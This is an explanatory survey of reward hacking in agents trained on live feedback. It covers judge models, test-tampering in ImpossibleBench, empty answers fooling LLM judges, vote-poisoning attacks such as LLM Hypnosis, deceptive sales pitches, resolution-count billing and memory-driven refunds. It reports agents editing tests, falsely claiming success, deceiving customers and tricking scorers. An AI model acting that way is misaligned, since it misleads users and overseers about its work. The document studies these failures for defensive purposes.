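Some users might also reward bad code on purpose. One commenter asked whether a small group could repeatedly accept suggestions that used a malicious software package, until Composer began to recommend it to everyone. The group supplying the reward would have no reason to complain about the result. The commenter gave no evidence that this has happened.

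### Longer tasks and rarer feedback

Composer usually got feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background for several hours before the user returns. They argue that feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because users would judge a finished result instead of a single edit. That seems plausible for obvious questions, such as whether a new feature works, but less so for hidden defects, because there is more code to check. The tasks in CursorBench already require a median of 181 changed lines.

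Longer tasks also don't fit into a five-hour cycle. An agent that starts an eight-hour task will still be working on it when Cursor releases the next checkpoint. If Cursor trained only on tasks that finished within the cycle, the agent would learn mainly from short ones. Cassano says the company has been trying to shorten the interval between updates but will eventually have to lengthen it.

One reward at the end of a long session also gives little information about which step went wrong. In Composer 2's simulated training, Cursor applied the final reward to everything the model wrote, including the summaries it made to keep working when it ran out of space. A successful session therefore reinforced the model's mistakes along with its good decisions.

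With Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor added feedback on individual steps. If the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, then recovers and finishes the task, the mistake hardly affects the final reward. So Cursor inserts a reminder of the available tools at the point of the mistake and measures how this changes the probabilities of the model's next words. It then trains the model to produce similar probabilities without the reminder, for that step only. This should make long tasks easier to learn from, but Cursor has to know what the mistake was before it can write the reminder, so the method wouldn't reveal a hack that nobody had noticed.

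Cursor has also considered adapting Composer to particular organisations. Feedback would then come from fewer users, so it would be harder to tell a real change in the agent's behaviour from chance. If everyone in a company tended to skip the same safety check, the agent could learn to skip it too without anyone objecting.

Cursor has said little about real-time RL since the spring of 2026. Its announcement of Composer 2.5 discusses simulated training but doesn't mention the live cycle. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, from July, describes a model trained jointly with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of how developers work with agents. The reinforcement learning it describes took place in environments that engineers and other agents had built and tested beforehand. SpaceX bought Cursor in August and renamed it Grok Build on 30 November, according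 to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Neither model announcement makes clear whether Composer still learns from its users every few hours.

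## OpenClaw-RL: reading success from the next message or tool result

Cursor's engineers decided, for one product, which user actions counted as good or bad. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, first published in March 2026) leaves such judgments to a language model. The system trains several kinds of agent, including OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on a person's own computer. Every action an agent takes is followed by something, such as a reply from the user, a test result, a change on the screen, or a command's exit code, a number that shows whether the command failed. A judge model reads what followed and decides whether the action was good.

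This method doesn't need a rating button or rules written for each product, so one system can train agents that chat, write code or click through websites. But the agent, its user or a stranger can often influence the evidence the judge reads.

### From the next event to a reward

The model runs on a server, and the software on the user's computer calls it whenever the agent has to act. Each call includes what has happened since the last action, so the server needs no separate request to collect evidence. The judge uses the agent's output and the next event to score each action +1 for good, −1 for bad or 0 for unclear. The system can run the judge several times and use the majority vote as the reward. Meanwhile, the agent keeps working, and the system updates the model's weights after every 16 examples.

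The judge is instructed to vote +1 if the user says thanks or moves on, or if a tool returns a result without an error, and −1 if an error appears, or if the user asks for a change or repeats the request in other words. These rules produce the wrong vote in some ordinary cases. For example, they call for +1 when a user gives up, fixes the file by hand and starts on something else, and −1 when a user gets exactly what she asked for but then changes her mind and asks for a change.

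Repeated votes help only with random mistakes. If each vote is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is wrong about 10% of the time. But if a user politely says "thanks" after a failure, all three votes will probably be +1. In experiments with general agents, Wang and colleagues used three votes for agents that operate a screen and one for the rest.

OpenClaw gives one response to each request, so there is no group of attempts to average into a baseline, and the vote itself serves as the advantage.

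### How a correction changes individual words

A reply such as "you should have checked the file first" shows what the model should change, which a vote of −1 doesn't. When the judge finds a useful correction like this in the next event, it writes a hint of one to three sentences. The system then trains the model towards the word probabilities it would have had with the hint in view, much as Cursor does with its reminders for Composer 2.5. But Cursor supplies the reminders itself, while OpenClaw-RL takes its hints from the next event.

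At each point in the response, the system considers the model's four most likely words. For a word v, let p(v) be its probability without the hint and h(v) its probability with it. The training signal for that word is

A(v) = w(v) × clip(ln(h(v) / p(v))),

where w(v) is the word's share of the probability among the four, and "clip" keeps the logarithm between −1 and 1.

Suppose a user complains about bold text. At the start of a sentence, the model gives a 60% probability to a bold marker and 20% to the word "The". With the hint "write in plain text", these become 6% and 50%. The logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability is −2.3 for the marker, which the limit cuts to −1, and 0.92 for "The". If we ignore the other two words, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so the signals are −0.75 for the marker, which makes it less likely, and +0.23 for "The", which makes it more likely.

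A bad hint can do damage at the same level of detail. The judge therefore writes three hints, and the system picks the one that changes the model's likely words the least. When Wang and colleagues chose hints at random instead, a larger model needed 16.1 sessions to learn its users' preferences, compared with about 12.5 with the rule. But the rule may pass over a correct hint that calls for a very different answer. In a separate experiment with tool use, responses kept growing without the limit on each word until half of them ran past the maximum length, compared with a fifth when the limit was on.

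### Ten sessions with simulated users

Wang and colleagues tested the agent with three users, all simulated by a language model. A student used the agent to help with maths homework, a teaching assistant used it to grade the work, and a teacher used it to write comments. The agent was a model with 4 billion parameters, and the same model served as the judge.

The student objected to bold text, numbered lists and boxed answers. The teaching assistant rejected comments of fewer than 100 tokens, and the teacher wanted warm phrases such as "well done!" The first message of a session never mentioned these preferences, so the agent could know them only from earlier sessions. The researchers counted how many sessions it took before the agent's first answer was right for that user three times in a row.

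| Method | Sessions, three users sharing a model | Sessions, one model per user |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Votes only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0, which stores memories | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee, which stores memories | 14.9 | 15.1 |

The figures are averages over five runs. Votes and hints work better together, because every scored action gets a vote but only some replies contain a correction. When each user had a separate model, changing the weights was no faster on average than saving notes and leaving the weights unchanged. For the student it was slower, taking 19.2 sessions against 13.4 with Mem0. But an agent that learns by changing its weights doesn't have to reread a growing store of notes each time it works.

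The 10.3-session result comes from the shared model. The count appears to be per user. If so, that model had learned from about 30 sessions by then, which may explain part of its lead. Wang and colleagues suggest that the three users' aims are related, so that learning one helps with the others.

All three preferences are about form, and the measure does not account for whether the solutions, grades and comments were correct. The agent could satisfy the teaching assistant with a hundred tokens of padding. In one example, its comment was a single line giving the correct answer before training and several paragraphs of praise with emojis afterwards. The simulated users complained whenever they were displeased, but real users often leave without saying anything, so an agent would probably need more sessions to learn the same preference from them.

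The script for these users could also let the agent earn reward by falsely claiming to have finished. At the end of a session, the user asks the agent to save the text to a file, and finishes as soon as the agent says it has. The judge is given only the agent's latest output and what followed, so it can't tell whether the agent ever called the tool that writes the file. If the agent skipped the save and claimed success, the user would say the job was done, and the agent would probably get +1. If it reported that the save had failed, the user would probably ask it to try again, which counts as −1. Wang and colleagues don't report that their agent learned to do this, but the booking assistant in the earlier simulation learned to claim false success under similar conditions. Checking that the file exists would remove the incentive.

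### Four signs that a task is finished

The file check and the agent's claim are both signs of completion, but the agent can make the claim without doing the work. Developers use several such signs, which differ in what the agent can change to get the reward. Suppose the firm with the 100 invoices also has an agent that collects overdue payments from customers.

| Sign of completion | Example | What the agent can change to get the reward |
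|---|---|---|
| A state checked in the world | The bank's records show the payment | How it gets the customer to pay |
| A test within the agent's reach | A script compares payments with invoices | The script, or the files it reads |
| A status the agent sets | The invoice is marked "paid" | The status |
| A judge's reading of the agent's report | A model reads that the customer has paid | The wording, and what the report leaves out |

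The bank's records are the best of these because the agent can't write to them. But the agent can still get a payment in ways the firm wouldn't want, such as threatening the customer or offering an unapproved discount. The firm could reward only full payment, which would rule out the discount but not the threat. If a customer rightly disputes a bill, the correct outcome is no payment, and the agent gets no reward for it.

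A status that the agent sets itself is the weakest sign of success, because the agent can change it with one tool call. The firm can make the sign more reliable by having the bank's system or a clerk set the status instead.

An agent can influence an exit code because it writes the command that produces it. If it adds a command that always succeeds after one that fails, the exit code will usually indicate success. It can also choose commands that are unlikely to fail. OpenClaw's judge is instructed to treat any tool result without an error as a success, so an agent could collect +1 each time it lists the files in a folder.

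For general agents, Wang and colleagues use a stricter arrangement. In the tool-use experiment, for example, the judge sees the steps so far and decides whether the latest one helps to solve the problem. The system then adds the average vote to a separate score for the final outcome:

reward for a step = outcome + average vote.

Agents trained with this reward scored 0.25 in tool use and 0.33 in operating a screen, compared with 0.19 and 0.31 for agents rewarded for the outcome alone. So the votes can help, at least where something else checks the result. A deployed assistant often has no such check, so the votes have to replace the outcome as the reward.

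### Coding agents and the tests they can change

Software tests are the most common sign that a coding agent has completed its task, and the agent can often edit them. To measure how often agents exploit this, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025, *ImpossibleBench*) changed the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. In one version, they changed a single expected value, for example from 2 to 3. In the other, they added a check that conflicted with an existing one. They told the agents to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. Correct code would fail the changed tests, so any agent that passed must have broken the instructions.

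On 349 tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tests with one altered value and 54% of the contradictory ones. On 103 shorter, self-contained problems with one altered value, it passed only 2.9%. On the contradictory version of these short problems, it cheated in 1% of cases when told to stop if a test was wrong, and in up to 92% with looser instructions.

The agents cheated in four ways. Some edited the test. Some wrote code that recognised the test's exact input and returned the expected answer. Some counted how many times the test had called their code, so that they could return different outputs for the same input. Others replaced an ordinary value with an object programmed to count as equal to any text the test compared it with. On the contradictory tests from real projects, editing tests made up more than 79% of the cheating by the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, whereas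 GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods for at least 14% of their cheating.

A defence against one method therefore works better on some models than on others. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them, but not from writing code to fit the exact tests. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the agents then did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Zhong and colleagues also let the agent hand the task to a person, which cut cheating on the contradictory tests from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but made much less difference for Claude Opus 4.1.

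*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* says that models manipulate a judge first and tamper with tests and logs as they become more capable. That order doesn't fit coding agents well, because editing a test file is about the simplest way for them to cheat.

These models date from 2025, and the rates apply only to tasks that no honest agent could pass, so cheating in ordinary work should be much rarer. Zhong and colleagues also didn't train the agents on the results. Training would give impossible tasks an influence out of proportion to their number, because every success on them is a cheat. Suppose an agent attempts such a task eight times and cheats once. The cheat scores 1 and the seven honest failures score 0, so the cheat has an advantage of +0.875 and each honest attempt −0.125. Real users will set some impossible tasks without knowing it, as the designers of SWE-bench Pro did.

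Handing the task to a person also has to compete with cheating for reward. Say that a pass earns 1, a detected cheat −1 and a handover 0.3. If a monitor catches a share c of cheats, cheating earns an average of

(1 − c) − c = 1 − 2c,

which is more than 0.3 whenever c is below 35%. The monitor doesn't have to be very good, but the agent can learn to get past it. If the handover reward is too high, the agent will also hand over tasks that it could have finished, much as Composer asked questions to avoid risky edits.

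Zhong and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 as monitors that read the agents' work to catch cheating. They caught 86–89% of cheats on the short problems, but only 42–65% on the real software projects. In one case they missed, the task was to stop using an outdated name for a database setting, but the altered test required the old name. The agent kept preferring the old name and explained that this preserved "backward compatibility", meaning that older programs would still work. That is often a good reason in software, and Claude Opus 4 accepted it, even though preferring the old name defeated the purpose of the task. An agent rewarded for passing this monitor would learn to give such explanations more often.

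### Judges that reward empty answers

A judge can also reward an answer that contains no solution. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found this when one of their training runs collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each answer with a correct reference answer and gave 1 or 0. The model's answers eventually shrank to opening phrases of fewer than 30 tokens, such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and the judge kept marking them correct.

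The researchers then gave ten empty answers, including a colon and a blank space, to a range of judges on five sets of questions. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted them 81% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 67%, GPT-4o 15%, Claude Sonnet 4 12% and OpenAI's o1 6%. Despite its low average, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted a blank space as the correct answer to 58% of the problems in one maths collection.

An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the fault, because it would use normal answers, which aren't empty. On normal answers, Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with human graders, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Training exposed the fault because it reinforces any answer the judge accepts, however odd.

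Extra votes did not reliably help. Zhao and colleagues had the judges reason step by step and took the majority of five verdicts. Qwen2.5-72B then accepted 51% of empty answers, down from 67%, but the smaller Qwen2.5-7B accepted 40%, up from 13%. Retraining worked much better. They collected 20,000 opening sentences from real solutions, labelled them as incorrect, and added them to the training data for a 7-billion-parameter judge. It then accepted only 0.1% of the empty answers, none of which had appeared in the added data, and still agreed with human graders. But they knew which fault to look for because a model had already exploited it.

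OpenClaw-RL's judge is partly protected against this hack because it is given the message or tool result that follows the answer. A user who asks for help and gets only the word "Solution" will complain. The protection is weaker when the user can't see the fault, or when the next event is a tool result that nobody has read.

Surface tricks can also work on judges that screen for harm. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a review of attacks on judge models, describes an attack that gets a model to put emojis in its own harmful responses, which disrupts how the judge splits text into tokens. An agent with enough freedom may also target the scorer directly. The OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July worked together for days to trick their scorer into accepting cheats, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026),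 Greenblatt's summary of his investigation with the research non-profit METR.

### When the reply comes from someone with an interest

Other people can also game the reward, because the judge relies on messages they write. Suppose the invoice agent asks a supplier for a missing delivery record, and the supplier replies that the agent should have paid first and asked later. The judge may treat this as a correction, vote −1 and write the hint "pay before asking for the delivery record." The next update then makes the agent more likely to pay without checking. If the agent instead pays at once and the supplier thanks it warmly, the judge may vote +1.

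A web page could do the same by including text that tells the judge the agent has completed its task. Such a trick would affect later conversations too, because the training changes the model's weights. Wang and colleagues warn that misleading corrections and malicious instructions could poison a model that learns directly from them, and they call for stronger filtering of the training data. A developer could take hints only from the account holder's messages. This would block text from the supplier and the web page, but it would also discard useful error messages, and it wouldn't stop a malicious user.

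*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies what one such user could do to a model that everyone shares. The attacker can only send prompts and vote the model's answers up or down. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and give a true statement for heads or a false one for tails, then votes for the false one. In one experiment, the false statements described an imaginary animal called a wag.

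The coin matters because training needs some variety in the answers. If the model gives the false answer with probability p, and only that answer earns a reward, the basic update rule pushes the model towards it with an average strength proportional to

p × (1 − p).

This is about 0.01 when p is 1%, and 0.25 when p is 50%. So with the coin flip, each of the attacker's prompts is about 25 times as effective as waiting for the model to make the mistake by itself.

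The researchers simulated the attack on small open models, mainly one with 7 billion parameters. They mixed the attacker's votes with ordinary feedback and trained with KTO, the method that Williams and colleagues used for simulated thumbs ratings. To find the upper limit of the attack's effect, they first added the false examples directly to the training data, which an ordinary user couldn't do. With 200 false examples among 2,000, the model chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of its answers to open-ended questions. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%, so a developer watching that score wouldn't have noticed a problem.

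Hillel and colleagues report that the attack also works through prompts and votes alone. After a few hundred interactions, the model made the false claims in quite different contexts. The same method could plant false financial news and make the model write insecure code. The Hacker News commenter asked whether a group of users could teach Composer to recommend a malicious software package. These results suggest that this might be possible, although nobody has shown it on a live product.

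One attacker would rarely supply a tenth of a large company's feedback. Hillel and colleagues cite earlier research in which the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share, but 200 votes among a million could still have much less effect than 200 among 2,000. A company could limit how many examples it takes from each account, which would force the attacker to open more accounts. Filtering out prompts that dictate the answer would remove the coin flip, but also many honest requests to repeat or choose between given sentences.

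Giving every user a separate model would confine the effect of false votes to the attacker's own copy. But it would also lose the faster learning that OpenClaw's three simulated users got from sharing a model. And it would do little to stop the supplier, whose emails might reach many firms' agents.

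## Sales, votes, engagement and resolved tickets as rewards

Business metrics such as sales count what people do, so an agent can't raise them just by claiming success or fooling a judge model. It can still raise them by misleading the people whose choices they count. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) found that models trained to win sales, votes and engagement also made more false or harmful statements in most of its tests.

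### Competing for a simulated audience

El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For the sales task, each model wrote two pitches for each of 1,024 real electronic products, based on their descriptions. GPT-4o-mini played 20 customers with different biographies, who commented on both pitches and chose one. The other tasks worked the same way, but the models wrote either campaign statements based on candidates' biographies or social media posts based on news articles.

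The researchers trained the model in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained it to imitate the pitch that most customers preferred and discarded the other. In what they call text feedback, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments, so that it could learn what people liked about a pitch.

The customers saw the pitches but not the product description, so they couldn't tell when the model had invented a detail. After training, one model advertised a watch case as "soft and flexible silicone", although the description didn't mention the material.

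To measure this, El and Zou had the models write about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. GPT-4o compared each message with its source and flagged misleading claims, disinformation, populist rhetoric or encouragement of harmful behaviour. People checked 20 messages for each of the five measures. They agreed with GPT-4o on 16 of the 20 for encouragement of harmful behaviour and on 18 of the 20 for each of the other measures.

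| Gain after training | Change in harmful content | Share of messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales +6.3% | Deceptive marketing +14.0% | 2.28% to 2.60% |
| Vote share +4.9% | Disinformation +22.3% | 5.70% to 6.97% |
| | Populist rhetoric +12.5% | 26.69% to 30.01% |
| Engagement +7.5% | Disinformation +188.6% | 1.66% to 4.79% |
| | Encouraging harmful behaviour +16.3% | 1.60% to 1.86% |

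The gains in the first column are percentage points above an even split. "Sales +6.3%" means customers chose the trained model's pitch over the original model's in 56.3% of comparisons. They had to pick one of the two, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone would buy more.

El and Zou report these pairs in their summary, but only the engagement figures come from a single model. The 6.3% gain in sales came from a Llama model whose deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%. The 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing came from another version of Llama, which gained 5.9% in sales. In the election task, the gain in votes came from Llama, while both increases in harmful content came from Qwen, which gained only 2.4% in votes.

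### How much deception the training added

The percentages for harmful content are relative to low starting rates. The 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing is about three more misleading pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o checked each set of pitches three times, and in two of those checks it flagged exactly the same share before and after training. The evidence for the 188.6% increase in disinformation is much stronger. Qwen's false posts rose from about 17 to 49, and the three checks closely agreed. But Llama's false posts fell from about 80 to 57 in the same task, although its engagement also rose.

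El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers described by demographic facts such as age and income instead of a biography. Misleading pitches and populist rhetoric again increased on average. With text feedback, the share of Llama's pitches that were misleading rose from 2.44% to 3.58%. This is better evidence of deceptive marketing than the figure in the summary. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. Rewarding competitive success can make a model less honest, but the size and even the direction of the effect depend on the model and the audience.

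The increases occurred even though the researchers had explicitly told the models to stay truthful and keep to the source. An instruction makes a false claim less likely at first, but if the claim earns more reward and nothing penalises it, training makes it more likely again.

Deception seems to explain little of the gain in sales, unless GPT-4o missed many misleading pitches. Even if each of the three extra misleading pitches had turned a certain loss into a certain win, they would have added only 0.3 percentage points of that model's 5.9-point gain. A company could probably have removed the false claims and kept nearly all the extra sales, but it would have had to check the pitches for them, because the sales figure doesn't show which pitches were misleading.

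The gain carried over to real people. El and Zou showed participants pairs of pitches, one from Llama before training and one from after, and participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). They never received the product, so they could not be disappointed by it. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalise invented claims they know to be false, which would make the harm smaller than in the simulation.

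### When silence counts as a resolved ticket

Customer-service companies already charge by results. Intercom, for example, charges businesses $0.99 for each conversation resolved by Fin, an agent that answers their customers' questions. By Intercom's count, Fin resolves almost two million issues a week.

Intercom can count a customer's problem as resolved without the customer confirming it. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, part of Intercom's documentation, describes two kinds of resolution. In a confirmed resolution, the customer replies with something like "that helped". In an assumed resolution, the customer leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help. Intercom charges for an assumed resolution even if the customer left because the answer was frustrating, although Fin should hand the conversation to a person, free of charge, if it detects the frustration. With one optional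 setting, Intercom also charges when a customer asks for a person, is asked for more details and then stops replying.

Other vendors have similar rules. SparrowDesk (2026) classifies conversations as assumed resolutions when customers leave without replying. Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents* describes an extra step in which a language model verifies conversations flagged as resolved.

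In this invented example, 1,000 customers contact a business. The agent can answer 600 of them, and the other 400 have problems that only staff can fix, such as a wrong charge on their account. One version of the agent hands those 400 over to staff. The other sends them a link to the general policy and mentions that staff are very busy, and 150 of them give up. Of those 150, 30 later return to the same conversation and reach a person.

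| | Hands over | Discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the answer helped | 150 | 150 |
| Leave satisfied without replying | 450 | 450 |
| Give up and don't return | 0 | 120 |
| Reach a person | 400 | 280 |
| Counted as resolved | 600 | 720 |
| Bill at $0.99 each | $594 | $712.80 |
| Customers who got help | 1,000 | 880 |

The discouraging agent raises its resolution rate from 60% to 72% without solving any more problems. If its reward were the number of resolved tickets, it would get 0 both for handing a customer over and for trying and failing to discourage one, so the tactic would increase its total reward even if it rarely worked.

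Intercom's rules remove part of this incentive. If a customer returns to the same conversation, Intercom cancels the charge, even in a later billing period, so the count of 720 excludes the 30 who came back. But a post on Intercom's user forum, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), points out that this rule misses customers who email or phone instead. Intercom also charges $0.99 when Fin hands a customer over under a procedure the business set up for that purpose. A reward with the same rule would give the agent the same reward for handing over a wrongly charged customer as for making that customer give up.

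Under its billing rules, Intercom counts a resolution if Fin guesses at an answer and the customer doesn't reply, but not if Fin asks what the customer means and gets no reply. An agent rewarded by this count would learn to guess instead of asking. Composer had the opposite incentive, because it could avoid the penalty for a bad edit by asking a question.

### What Intercom uses for training

A vendor that charges for resolutions doesn't necessarily train its agent on them, but Intercom does train on a related measure. Its chief AI officer, Fergal Reid, described the method in a February 2026 interview on the podcast Chain of Thought. Intercom built a model that predicts whether an answer has resolved the customer's question, and uses the model's score as one of several rewards in reinforcement learning. Other rewards cover things such as the answer's length and its use of bullet points.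 In March, Intercom released Apex, its own model for writing Fin's answers, which it trained with reinforcement learning that VentureBeat describes as "grounded in real resolution outcomes".

Reid doesn't say whether the prediction model learned from assumed resolutions, confirmed ones or both, so it's unclear whether Intercom rewards silence. Intercom also trains offline, on past data, and tests each new model on live customers before adopting it. But its stated goal is a version of Fin that learns from every successful resolution, so what Intercom counts as successful would affect what Fin learns.

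Reid says Intercom must avoid building a "deflection machine". In live tests, Intercom checks that assumed resolutions rise and confirmed ones don't fall. Reid adds that the ratio between them should stay roughly constant, with about 30–40 confirmed resolutions for every 100 assumed ones. The ratio is the better check. In the invented example, confirmed resolutions stay at 150, so the discouraging agent passes the first test. But the ratio drops from 33 confirmed resolutions per 100 assumed ones to 26, which should alert Intercom to the problem.

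Reid says slower replies almost always lead to more resolutions and tend to increase confirmed ones too, perhaps because customers think the agent has worked harder. Intercom still believes faster replies are better for customers. An agent rewarded for confirmed resolutions could learn to write longer answers simply because they take longer to arrive.

Intercom has published results using both counts. Its *Announcing Fin Apex* (2026) describes a large gaming company whose resolution rate rose overnight from 68% to 75%, but doesn't report how many customers confirmed they had been helped. For the next version, Apex 2.0, Intercom reports 8.6% more confirmed resolutions and 16.5% fewer hallucinations. These results are better evidence because putting customers off wouldn't raise either figure.

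Intercom trains on Fin's conversations after removing identifying details, but not on conversations between customers and a business's human staff, according to its documentation (Doyle, 2025). This protects privacy, but it also means that if a staff member later tells a customer that Fin's answer was wrong, the correction isn't in the training data.

### Clicks instead of purchases

An agent usually finds out within minutes whether a customer has left the chat, but purchases are slower and much rarer, so companies often reward something that comes earlier. Meta rewarded clicks when it trained AdLlama, a model that suggests new wording for Facebook ads. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, say that the true goal is usually purchases, but that these were too sparse and gave a noisy signal. If one click in 50 leads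 to a purchase, it takes about 50 times as many views to detect a change in purchases as to detect the same percentage change in clicks.

Whether someone clicks on an advertisement depends on the picture, the product and the audience as well as the words. To isolate the effect of the words, Jiang and colleagues used past advertisements that had run with several texts while everything else stayed the same. They trained a reward model to prefer the text with more clicks per view, then trained AdLlama to write texts that the reward model scored highly. They subtracted a penalty for length from the reward because AdLlama tended to write texts that were too long.

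In a ten-week test with almost 35,000 advertisers, those with AdLlama got clicks on about 3.3% of views, compared with 3.1% for those with a model trained only to imitate good examples, a relative increase of 6.7%. Jiang and colleagues don't report whether purchases rose or whether the ad texts became less accurate. Advertisers had to approve each text before it ran, which should stop some false claims, but an advertiser who wants clicks may accept an exaggeration.

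YouTube had trouble with clicks long before companies trained language models on them. In a 2016 paper on its recommendation system, the engineers Covington, Adams and Sargin wrote that ranking videos by clicks often promoted deceptive ones that people didn't finish. The system ranked videos by expected watch time instead. Suppose 100 people click on a misleading title and watch for 30 seconds each, while 50 click on an honest one and watch for six minutes each. Ranking by watch time puts the honest video first, with 300 minutes against 50, even though it got half as many clicks.

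Watch time corrected a specific fault, and six minutes of attention is harder to fake or give by mistake than a click. But it also rewards videos that hold people's attention with a false story, or that they later wish they hadn't watched. Watch time can also rise while other signs of interest fall. *SalesLoop* (Zhang, 2026) cites a recommendation system where this happened after an update, with users interacting less with the content.

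### Waiting a month for a sale

Zhang's own system learns from actual sales at a maker of electric and other "new energy" cars. The company has far more potential customers, or leads, than its sales staff can call promptly. A language model ranks the leads using their details and past conversations, and the top 10,000 each day go to the staff first. Only about 1.5% of leads buy within 30 days. The system updates the model on the results every month.

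The reward for a lead who buys is

R = 1 / log₂(r + 1) × (1 − t/30),

where r is the position the model gave the lead and t is the number of days until the sale. A lead who doesn't buy earns 0. A sale on day 3 earns 0.9 if the model ranked the lead first, and about 0.09 if it ranked the lead 1,000th. Zhang reasons that quick sales show stronger intent. But a sale on day 30 earns 0, the same as no sale, so the model gets no credit for finding a careful buyer who takes a month to decide.

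The model's ranking also influences the results it learns from. Suppose that, in each of two groups of customers, 3% will buy if someone calls promptly but only 1% otherwise. If the model ranks one group at the top and the other at the bottom, so that only the first gets prompt calls, the first will buy three times as often and the data will appear to confirm the ranking. Zhang recognises that past sales reflect the staff's effort as well as the customer's interest, but the live reward has the same problem. Calling some low-ranked leads at random would help to separate effort from interest, but Zhang leaves such exploration to future work.

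To test the system, Zhang randomly assigned half of 280 sales specialists in two provinces to the model that kept learning and the other half to a frozen copy of the original. After 160 days, the groups using the learning model had made 4.7% more sales in one province and 8.7% more in the other. In the first province, though, the learning model was behind for about 70 days, so a manager who judged it after two months would probably have switched it off.

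Short-term results could also mislead in the other direction. The model should have needed 30 days of results before its first update, so both groups would have been using the same ranking for most of January. In the second province, the group with the learning model still made 350 sales that month, against 311 for the other group. Chance alone could produce a gap that large, so the company would have been rewarding luck if it had used January's sales as the reward for a new model.

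Zhang suggests using earlier signs of interest, such as test drives and showroom visits, so the model can learn weekly or even daily. But a model rewarded for test drives may favour people who enjoy driving new cars and have no plans to buy one.

### Costs that don't reach the company

Sales and resolution rates don't measure most of the harm to other people. El and Zou note that the public usually suffers the harm from deceptive marketing and disinformation, and that the companies responsible pay for it only if the law holds them liable. In the support example, the business pays for 120 false resolutions, while the customers still have wrong charges on their accounts.

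The company bears some of the harm through refunds, repeat contacts or cancellations, and can subtract these from the reward. Suppose 10% of shoppers buy a watch case after an honest pitch and 12% after a pitch that falsely calls it silicone. The company earns $10 on each case a shopper keeps and loses $5 in postage on each one returned.

| Pitch | Share who return it | Profit per 100 shoppers before returns | Profit after returns |
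|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 5% | $100 | $92.50 |
| False | 25% | $120 | $75 |
| False, but few buyers notice | 10% | $120 | $102 |

Subtracting returns makes honesty more profitable if a quarter of the misled buyers send the case back, but the false pitch still earns more if only a tenth do. The correction depends on buyers discovering the truth and bothering to complain, so it fails if the agent can make complaining harder. It also doesn't help people who believed the claim but never bought the product, or voters misled by a campaign statement, who have nothing to return.

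With these corrections, a business metric may still be a better reward than a thumbs-up for many routine tasks. Refunds and cancellations depend on what happened after the conversation, when the customer knows more. Companies also already record them for every customer, not only for those who choose to leave a rating. Reid argues that results from live customers are the best evidence Intercom has, because even its most carefully built offline tests can give different results from production. Lyft's success in learning from completed rides also supports using such metrics.

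A company can correct a bill more easily than a trained model. When a customer returns after two months, Intercom can cancel the $0.99 charge. If it had already trained a model on that conversation as a success, it would have to find and relabel the example, then retrain the model. By then, the agent might have used the same tactic on thousands of other customers.

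## A customer-service agent that learns from remembered ratings

An agent can also learn to game its reward while its weights stay frozen. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave customer-service agents a memory of past requests, how the agent had handled each one and how the customer had rated it. When a customer in one test asked what the exchange policy was, Gemini 2.5 Pro refunded the customer's latest order instead of explaining the policy.

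The model justified this with figures from its memory, where 99.5% of refunds and 2% of policy explanations had received a satisfaction score of at least 90 out of 100. It also cited an earlier customer who had asked about returns, received a refund without requesting one, and given a score of 99.

Shao and colleagues call this deployment-time reward hacking. The agent retrieves past cases into its context, the text a model reads before it answers, and infers which action will get the best rating. Pan and colleagues had already studied feedback loops within a model's context in 2024. *COBALT* (2026), a paper on code generation, draws on their work to examine what models do when a faulty test rejects a correct program. The models can't change the test, so they must either defend the program or make it incorrect to pass, and even the latest models made it incorrect in a considerable number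 of cases. The pressure to satisfy the feedback lasts for only one task there, but an agent that remembers its ratings carries it from one customer to the next.

### Forty cases with hand-written histories

To measure the effect, Shao and colleagues wrote ten cases each for service, sales, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent three remembered successes, three failures and a new request. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the replies of seven models, and human judges disagreed with it on at most two of the 40 cases for any model. These are the harmful choices it counted in one run:

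| Model | Service | Sales | Medicine | Finance | Total (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 9 | 6 | 1 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 32 |
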